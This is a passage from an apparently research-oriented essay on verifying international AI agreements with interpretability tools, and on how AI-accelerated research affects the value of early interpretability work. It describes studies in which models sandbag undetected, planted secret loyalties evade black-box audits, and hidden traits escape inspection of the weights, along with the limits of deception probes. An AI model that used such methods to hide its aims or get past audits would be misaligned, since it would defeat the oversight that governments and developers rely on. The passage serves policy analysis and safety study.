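| Size of a training run | Training records, sensors, rerunning random segments of the training | Almost nothing |
| Use of approved models only | Matching fingerprints of the weights | Nothing, because a match requires no understanding |
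| Dangerous capabilities | Behavioural tests | Some help in catching a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Hidden aims or loyalties | No adequate evidence yet | Probably the main evidence |
| Conditions for ending a pause | Undecided | Possibly a great deal |

Governments can count chips, so they have a reason to prefer the limits at the top of the table. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which wants independent parties to be able to confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. These are mostly questions about records and behaviour.

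If a model passes a test of a dangerous skill, nobody needs to look inside it to know that it has the skill. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may be holding back, and the auditors in the sandbagging game could not detect this from outputs alone.

The last row may describe the best opportunity to use interpretability in diplomacy. Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed without catastrophic risks, so somebody would have to decide when that point had come. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), everyone should be able to tell when the parties have met a condition for relaxing a limit, but the clearer a condition is, the less accurately it tends to track the research progress that matters. Checking whether a condition has been met may also require quite different methods from verifying the limit.

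"No state trains a model above a certain size" is a clear condition, and inspectors can check it by tracking chips. A condition like "we can tell an aligned successor from a scheming one" is much closer to what people would want to know before resuming, and it is partly a claim about internals. If governments adopted something like it, interpretability research done during the pause could help decide when the pause ended. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* also argues that states will prefer agreements with a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks may change quickly. If no one knew how to meet the condition, it would look like a permanent ban, and some governments might refuse to sign or cheat.

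### Secrecy in arms control

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms control deal needs enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They find that this tension undermined arms control between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War. Harack and colleagues call it the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI on secret work, so a tool that let a rival read a model's internals could expose that work as well as any treaty violation.

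Better technology can ease the tension. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. Counting missiles still leaves the question of whether a warhead that a state hands over for dismantling is genuine, and the owner cannot let inspectors see how it works. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014):

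1. Inspectors obtain a reference warhead that they have reason to trust, for example by choosing one at random from a deployed missile.
2. The owner secretly gives each detector a starting count. The count is a fixed total minus the number of neutrons that would reach that detector through the reference warhead.
3. The two sides fire neutrons through the warhead under inspection, and the detectors add these to their starting counts.
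4. If the warhead matches the reference, every detector ends near the same total, and the inspectors see a blank image.

Suppose the fixed total is 1,000, and the reference warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 800 to another. The owner starts the detectors at 700 and 200, so both finish at about 1,000. If somebody had removed material from the part of a warhead in front of the first detector, 450 neutrons might get through, and that detector would show 1,150. Random variation would be only about 32 either way, so the extra 150 would stand out.

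The owner could disguise a fake by choosing starting counts that suited it. To prevent this, the owner prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors randomly choose which one to use on the reference warhead. A set rigged for the fake would make the reference look wrong. An owner who rigged one set would go undetected half the time in one round, but only about 3 percent of the time in five rounds.

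This method proves that two objects are the same without revealing what either is like. That is comparatively easy for AI models, since software can compare two sets of weights exactly. Choosing the reference is harder. Inspectors can trust a warhead from a deployed missile because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. But a model in daily use might still have a hidden loyalty, so somebody has to examine the reference model itself.

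Civilian nuclear inspections may offer a closer parallel. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what AI governance might learn from the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. An AI treaty could treat a refusal to let inspectors test a model's internals the same way, if the state had agreed to the test in advance.

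### A ban on secretly loyal models

Suppose State A trains a powerful model and shares it with State B for use in its ministries. Baker and colleagues list such sharing among the rules a treaty might contain. The treaty also forbids either state to supply a model that secretly serves its maker against its users. State A cannot hide this model in another building, so the weak link described above matters less. State B can question the model for as long as it likes, but a secretly loyal model might behave impartially until an important decision came up. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that tests from outside a model usually missed a planted loyalty, even when the auditors knew whom it served, though knowing this helped.

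Inspectors would first have to prove that the weights they examine are the ones in use. Harack and colleagues rely on cryptographic commitments for this. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but it lets the owner prove later that the data has not changed. Equipment in State A's data centre would record a commitment to the weights whenever it loaded them. State A would then load the model into a neutral data centre built and guarded by both states, where software would confirm that the model's commitment matched the recorded one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic so that both sides could check it later.

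Inspectors could also check the answers the ministries had received. State A would first commit to a record of every answer, and the inspectors would then choose a random sample to reproduce with the inspected weights. If 1 percent of the answers had come from a different model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

Matching weights do not rule out favouritism, though. State A could introduce it through the standing instructions that accompany every question, or through a filter that edits the answers. Harack and colleagues suggest checking the standing instructions too. Inspectors would need to fingerprint the whole service, including any filter.

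The second problem is protecting State A's secrets. Baker and colleagues would let both states review the testing program beforehand and release only a very small result, such as pass or fail. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 billion bytes at two bytes per weight. Nobody could steal the model this way, but a few bits could reveal whether State A had used a particular dataset.

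Interpretability is hard to do through such a narrow channel. Baker and colleagues mention that the approved program might run the model without allowing arbitrary access to individual weights. A fixed probe would still work if the program could read activations. An open-ended search would be much harder, because investigators need to see each finding to decide where to look next, and a list of the model's features could reveal a lot about its training. An AI agent could search inside the neutral data centre and send out only a short finding, but State B would then have to accept one AI system's account of another's internals. State B could ask for a rerun, but only inside the same sealed centre.

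The centre itself may not be secure. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. They think the protective features in current AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Separate devices that both sides have inspected would avoid some of the weaknesses, but Baker and colleagues expect states could get around either kind of protection until research makes substantial progress.

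Both sides will have trouble trusting the inspection tool. State A will want to read its code to check that it is not a spying device, while State B will want to keep some of its tests secret so that State A cannot train the model to pass them. Harack and colleagues suggest open testing infrastructure with secret test content, along with methods for showing that a secret test does what its owner claims. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published work on verification could also guide people who want to evade it. Published methods for finding hidden aims carry the same risk.

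The most capable tools for reading activations are themselves language models. If State B's inspectors built a natural language autoencoder from State A's model, they would be relying on a copy of the model they suspected of disloyalty. If they used their own model, State A could suspect that the tool was loyal to State B, which the clause forbids. A simple probe is less powerful, but both sides can examine everything in it. A formal proof would be better, because either state could recheck it without trusting the other. So far, though, researchers can write such proofs only for tiny networks.

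Inspection also has a limit in principle. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, the maker of some simple kinds of model can hide a trait that no efficient inspection will find, even one with access to the full weights.

Even if both sides trusted a tool, they could dispute its findings. Jiralerspong and Bricken found political features in both a Chinese and an American model. A model trained mostly on one country's writing is likely to share some of that country's views, and its makers may not have intended or hidden this. The clause would have to define whose interests count, how much favouritism is too much and what makes it secret. Findings could also depend on ordinary research choices, as they did in Mahale's circuit searches. A treaty could fix the method in advance, but then State A would know exactly which test its model had to pass.

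False alarms would be a serious problem, because even a wrong accusation against a state has consequences. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses in staged scenarios while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Suppose a test for loyalty did equally well on whole models, and inspectors used it on 200 honest models and one disloyal one. They could expect two false alarms and at most one true alarm, so about two alarms in three would be false.

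Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous signs in stages. Inspectors could request an explanation, investigate a particular point, or demand narrow but more intrusive checks. If doubts remained, they could call for a temporary shutdown of some computers or for partial penalties. This would be a sensible way to use white-box evidence, because an alarm from a probe would justify further questions, but a state would need stronger evidence before withdrawing from the treaty.

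That evidence might be visible behaviour. If inspectors strengthened a suspicious direction and the model began to favour State A, they could search for an ordinary request that produced the same effect. Officials who knew nothing about neural networks could then watch the model misbehave. Finding nothing suspicious would be much weaker evidence, because the tool might have missed a loyalty to State A. Interpretability would therefore be more useful to State B for exposing a violation than for confirming compliance, though the risk of exposure might deter State A from cheating.

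### The state of diplomacy

Governments are far from agreeing to inspections like these. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow automated AI development without naive trust. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) says new tools could make AI governance credible without making states or firms reveal their secrets. Both arguments assume that the two governments want a deal.

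On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires anyone to inspect a model, but officials could use the dialogue to discuss which tests each side would accept.

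On 29 September, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor chosen by an American company might reassure the US government, but the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on one.

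The companies' promises to admit outside evaluators may matter more for interpretability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this commitment (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

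If these evaluators are allowed to read activations as well as outputs, they will have access that Seth and Sankarapu say independent verifiers lack. They could then practise parts of the procedure with a cooperative company, such as proving which weights are in use or searching for a planted loyalty with a program that reveals only a few results. A foreign government would still need evaluators it trusted, and would probably have to let foreign evaluators into its own country's companies in return.

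## How long can research still pay off after arrival, and does earlier work help?

Some of the agreements companies and governments are discussing would slow AI development and give researchers more time to study models' internals. The time they need depends on how fast they can work once AI systems do most of the research. Both quantities are uncertain, but simple arithmetic relates them.

### An illustrative model

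Suppose a programme to understand large networks needs 20 more years at today's pace, and transformative AI arrives in 6 years. These numbers are invented. On arrival, 14 years of work remain. If AI then speeds up the research tenfold, the researchers finish in 1.4 years, and if it speeds it up fivefold, they finish in 2.8. Let s be the speed-up, and let W be the number of years between arrival and the point at which the important decisions become irreversible. The programme finishes in time if

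14 / s ≤ W.

If the window lasts a year and a half, a tenfold speed-up is enough and a fivefold one isn't.

The same speed-up reduces the value of work done now. If researchers did one more year of work before arrival, 13 years of work would remain instead of 14. At a tenfold speed-up, that would save a tenth of a year after arrival.

| Speed-up after arrival | Time needed for the remaining 14 years of work | Time saved by one extra year of work before arrival |
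|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 years | 6 months |
| 5 times | 2.8 years | 10 weeks |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 50 times | 15 weeks | 1 week |

Saving five weeks matters only if the programme would otherwise finish less than five weeks too late. Suppose the window is equally likely to have any length up to three years. An extra year of early work raises the chance of finishing in time from about 53 to 57 percent at a tenfold speed-up, and from about 7 to 13 percent at a fivefold speed-up. Early work helps more when AI speeds up research less, but the programme is then much more likely to fail.

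This changes if AI cannot speed up some of the work. Suppose 2 of the 20 years consist of such work, for example collecting data that accumulates only with time. If researchers leave it until after arrival, they need 3.2 years to finish, 2 for this work and 1.2 for the rest. If they do it first, they have 14 years of ordinary work left and finish in 1.4 years, almost two years sooner.

The model undervalues the research by counting nothing until the programme is complete, since partial results can also inform decisions. But it also overvalues the research by treating the window as fixed. AI that speeds up interpretability will probably speed up capability research too, which would bring the irreversible decisions closer. Suppose that, at today's pace, capability researchers are 7 years of work away from those decisions and interpretability researchers have 14 years of work left. To finish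 in time, interpretability researchers need to speed up at least twice as much as capability researchers, whether that means speed-ups of 4 and 2 times or 200 and 100 times. If both fields speed up equally, the programme won't finish in time.

A negotiated pause would avoid this problem, because it would hold back capability research while interpretability researchers kept their AI assistance. In a race, the payoff from interpretability research depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more.

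### How much AI is speeding up capability research

The best recent evidence on capability research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

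The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

The estimate could be too high because most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, and models may have improved less on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was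 speeding up the company's research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Employees reported far larger gains than the benchmarks show. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In the model above, a twelvefold speed-up would let researchers finish the remaining 14 years of work in 14 months. But the interpretability field may only double its pace even if its researchers feel twelve times as fast, and the work would then take 7 years.

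Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the figure from September's announcement. Anthropic's post put it at under 1 percent in February and noted that the company used its own models to make the ratings. Staff told METR that research advances mainly through people working with AI assistance, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

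### Would interpretability speed up as much?

These figures are for capability research, and interpretability may not keep pace. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capability research. It rates each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how easily researchers can tell success from failure, and combines the ratings into a weighted score. A higher score means that AI should speed up the area more easily. Interpretability scored 5.53, a little above the safety average of 5.21 but below the capability average of 6.45. On quality of feedback, interpretability scored 3.88 and training efficiency scored 9.12.

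Much of interpretability's score comes from the judgement that a shortage of labour holds the field back more than a shortage of computing power, so AI workers would help it a great deal. Without that factor, its score would fall to about 4.6 and the capability average would rise to about 7.3. The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is highly uncertain. The scores also aren't speed-ups, so they can't go into the formula. But if they are even roughly right, interpretability will lose ground to capability research in a race.

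*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* is more hopeful, ranking mechanistic interpretability second of ten safety fields. It rates the field's feedback 5 out of 5 because researchers can steer a model with a claimed feature and see whether its output changes. This applies to improving existing methods. The author expects new methods to also require some human insight, although more computing power might replace part of it.

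A researcher at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, makes a similar distinction in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. AI agents could soon try many variations on a sparse autoencoder or label its features, but inventing a new kind of interpretability would be much harder to automate than a typical capability project. Researchers have struggled for five years to agree on how to evaluate a new approach, so an AI system would have no clear target.

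A programme that aims at near-complete understanding probably includes some work that AI speeds up greatly and some that it speeds up much less, and the slower work would limit the overall speed-up. If AI sped up half of the remaining 14 years of work 50 times and the other half only 3 times, the faster half would take about seven weeks and the slower half 2.3 years, so the overall speed-up would be less than sixfold. Even if AI did the faster half instantly, the overall speed-up would be only sixfold.

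A commenter on the ranking suspects that such distinctions will not last. In the commenter's view, models already have enough technical knowledge but lack the general ability to do exploratory research, and once they gain it, AI will automate all the safety fields at about the same time. If that ability sped up capability research equally, interpretability would neither fall further behind nor catch up.

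### How long the window might stay open

Estimates of how long people will be able to act on new results are judgements, because nobody can measure this. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates months or years for a world where existing safety methods have broken down and people are trying to buy time for new ones. He thinks delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard even after dramatic evidence of danger, and is less likely than not to happen. With a four-year window, the programme in the model would need a speed-up of 3.5 times.

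The Apollo researcher thinks that a period of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI becomes the best or the worst technology people have ever built. Finishing 14 years of work in three years would mean working about 4.7 times as fast, and finishing it in three months would mean working 56 times as fast. Amodei hoped export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years. Even if they spent all of it on interpretability, the programme would have to go 7 to 14 times as fast.

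Forecasts of AI progress suggest the window could be at the short end. The January forecast cites an estimate by Forethought, a research organisation, of about a 60 percent chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. It also cites a survey in which experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI research would speed up threefold by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8 percent. METR estimates a twofold speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026, which makes those answers look cautious, although METR and the survey did not measure quite the same thing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He thinks AI systems may be less than a year from being able to improve themselves without people.

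Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress has at least doubled in speed, plausibly because AI has automated research. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

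If Cotra's extrapolation were right, arrival would be about one year away instead of six, and 19 of the 20 years of work would remain. But she calls it naive, and it assumes nothing gets in the way. METR saw no major bottleneck over the next 12 months but was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. As thezvi points out, Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. So the evidence that capability research is accelerating is much stronger than the evidence that it will keep accelerating until people run out of time.

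A window of a given length may also contain less useful work than the formula implies. Christiano expects a period of chaos in which immediate threats take up most of people's attention. He thinks AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop", optimised for short-term performance, and that even very competent systems will struggle to divide some problems among many copies in a short time. People may also not have time to understand a solution in an unfamiliar area well enough to rely on it. These problems would slow conceptual work most, so he thinks people should do as much of it as possible beforehand. His example of early thinking that lasted is his own 2016 essay on how transformative AI might look, which he considers a good description of 2026, though this is a single favourable case that he chose and judged himself.

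### Work that keeps its value

The most obvious work to do before arrival is work that AI cannot speed up. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives the example of research on ageing, which requires following people for years, however quickly AI analyses the data. The Apollo researcher's examples are improving physical security, changing an organisation's habits, and getting a company to agree to use scarce computing power for safety.

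Interpretability has fewer obvious examples of work that needs to be done early, since researchers can copy a network and experiment on it at any speed. One is comparing activation-reading tools with models' written reasoning while models still produce it. Another is building a method's track record. A government that has watched a method succeed and fail for ten years has evidence that it couldn't have about a method invented last month, even if the new method is better.

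In that essay, from April 2025, Vladimir Nesov describes another way research can have lasting value. He argues that an unfinished research agenda can guide AI systems that later do research. If people have developed no agendas, they will have to rely on the AI systems' own judgement about which questions matter. Even a theory that people would need decades to make practical could therefore be worth starting, because AI systems might finish it. The argument holds even if transformative AI is certain to arrive soon. Nesov applied it mainly to the theory of agents and decisions, and contrasted this with interpretability of language models, which he thought more likely to have short-term uses. Ambitious interpretability is closer to the theoretical work, since it has few uses until it is far advanced.

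Work that shows which approaches to pursue can save far more time than ordinary progress. In the model with a tenfold speed-up, a year of ordinary work before arrival saves five weeks. A year spent showing that a popular approach can't work would save six months if AI researchers would otherwise have spent six months on it. A year spent making a hopeless approach look promising could waste as much time.

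Some people who replied to Nesov accept that unfinished work can give direction but doubt that anybody will follow it. One commenter says that a company's AI researchers will pursue an agenda only if its leaders choose it or let the AI systems choose. This commenter concludes that people who do long-term research should try to build credibility, since an agenda that company leaders don't respect will probably get no computing power. A second commenter disagrees because several companies sell access to models close to their best, and outsiders can use those models on any problem they like.

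Others answer that companies may keep most of their computing power once AI can automate research, and may stop selling models that are too useful for cyberattacks. If progress accelerates, being 90 days behind could mean using something like GPT-2 while the companies use GPT-4. METR's assessment gives this worry some support. Anthropic had earlier estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders already work with weaker systems, though not yet ones too weak for research.

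In another reply, a commenter grants that an AI system would do better with a half-finished paper than with nothing, but guesses that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. The commenter thinks researchers should instead do safety work with immediate uses, and includes interpretability in that group. The commenter gives no calculation for the factor of ten, though it happens to match the model's result for ordinary work at a tenfold speed-up.

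The same commenter worries that a flawed agenda might entrench bad ideas, and suggests leaving AI systems less but better guidance, perhaps on how to verify results. The commenter also suspects that researchers who like long-term theory find Nesov's argument convincing because it lets them keep doing that work. That is a fair suspicion, but it applies equally to people who like quick experiments. The worry about flawed agendas is more serious, because people tend to think their own agendas are sound.

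### What happened when AI researchers started from human ideas

An Anthropic study bears on both Nesov's argument and the worry about flawed agendas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported in August 2026 on teams of AI agents that tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and deception, in small open models. For each kind, they followed the same procedure:

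1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and proposed ways to train the model.
3. Each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on several benchmarks, and the agents saw the scores, shared their findings and tried again for up to 48 hours.
5. The researchers tested the results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

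The best-scoring method beat the original model on the unseen benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't see their scores and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

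The researchers then gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. If this held for all research, Nesov would be wrong, because the agents would need no direction from people.

But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the current version of the study, states that this comparison "does not test whether human ideas help". Both groups had read the same survey of earlier research, nearly all of it presumably by people. In runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score with the survey, and 20.7 percent without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

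The agents' choices show more clearly that earlier work guided them. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on an approach that people had published in 2023. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, they combined safety training with editing the refusal direction, which interpretability researchers had described in 2024. An interpretability result therefore guided AI agents' research two years after its publication, though it was a finished result with published methods rather than a half-built theory.

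The same pattern shows how a flawed agenda could mislead agents. Within each problem, most agents converged on whatever approach dominated the published research. They abandoned it when something else scored better, as happened with jailbreaks and with models that hide their uncertainty. They could correct course because each problem had several benchmarks that the researchers had checked carefully. If the agents had been trying to find out whether a network contains a mechanism for recognising when it is being tested, they could not have learned from a score that the dominant approach was wrong, and reviewers might have missed the error too.

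The study therefore provides only limited evidence about tasks without clear scores. Its current title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", and its researchers say the results may not extend to open-ended work that people find hard to supervise. They also expect progress to slow on failures that appear only when a model works for days, because each experiment would take days instead of half an hour. Some interpretability tasks have clear scores, such as the estimation problems in the Alignment Research Center's contest, and AI agents may soon outperform people on these. For such tasks, a human idea probably adds little unless it changes what the score measures.

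People still seem to supply most of the ideas in science. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. Generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2 percent of sessions in Anthropic's general tools and 2.1 percent in its programming tool, although researchers spend 7.1 percent of their working time on this. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 and 48.1 percent, respectively. Researchers may avoid using AI for ideas because it is bad at them or because they enjoy that part of the job, but these figures don't show which.

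The Apollo researcher's advice, which fits this evidence, is that researchers should write detailed proposals for AI systems to carry out later and work out in advance how to judge the results. They should expect later AI systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The preparation would still be worthwhile if it gave people a head start of a few months, because Agent N could then begin helping with the safety of Agent N+1 on the day Agent N became available.

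### Should researchers plan for early or late arrival?

Whether slow research is worth the effort also depends on which arrival date to plan for. In a rough note from January 2026, Forethought compares how much good the same effort would do if full automation of AI research arrived at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

Forethought expects a later transition to be slower. Improvements to software can feed back into AI progress faster than improvements to chips, and AI will probably automate the software work earlier, so an early transition would be driven mostly by software. Also, if each improvement is hard to make, progress will be slow both before automation, which delays the transition, and after it. A slower transition would give people longer to use AI researchers that are about as capable as humans and still under control, and research that takes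 a long time to become useful needs that extra time.

Treating the automation of AI research as the arrival date, the illustrative programme would need these speed-ups:

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Work left, out of 20 years | Speed-up needed in a 6-month window | Speed-up needed in a 3-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 19 years | 38 times | 6.3 times |
| 2035 | about 11 years | 22 times | 3.7 times |
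| 2045 | about 1 year | 2 times | none |

If Forethought is right that early dates go with fast transitions, the 2027 case belongs nearer the 6-month column and the 2035 case nearer the 3-year column. The programme would then need a speed-up of roughly 38 times for 2027 and 4 times for 2035. For 2045, it would be nearly finished before AI could take over. So the argument that research pays off after arrival matters most for the dates in between, when the work is unfinished but there is still time to finish it.

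That doesn't settle which timeline people should focus on. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation came around 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Someone would therefore do more good by focusing on the 2027 case only if they could reduce takeover risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as in the 2035 case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately could do this, because few others could contribute in time. Funders probably could not, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a year or two.

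These estimates rest on rough guesses about the value of whole futures, including how much worse the world would be if authoritarian governments controlled more of it, and the note expresses limited confidence in its conclusions. The distinction between researchers and funders is more persuasive because it assumes only that money takes longer to put to use than skills people already have. It suggests that an experienced interpretability researcher should lean towards work that could inform decisions by the end of 2027, while a funder has more reason to pay for a programme that AI systems will help to finish. But a funder who waits until AI can do the work may find few people who know what to ask of it, which was Hubinger's worry about automated research.
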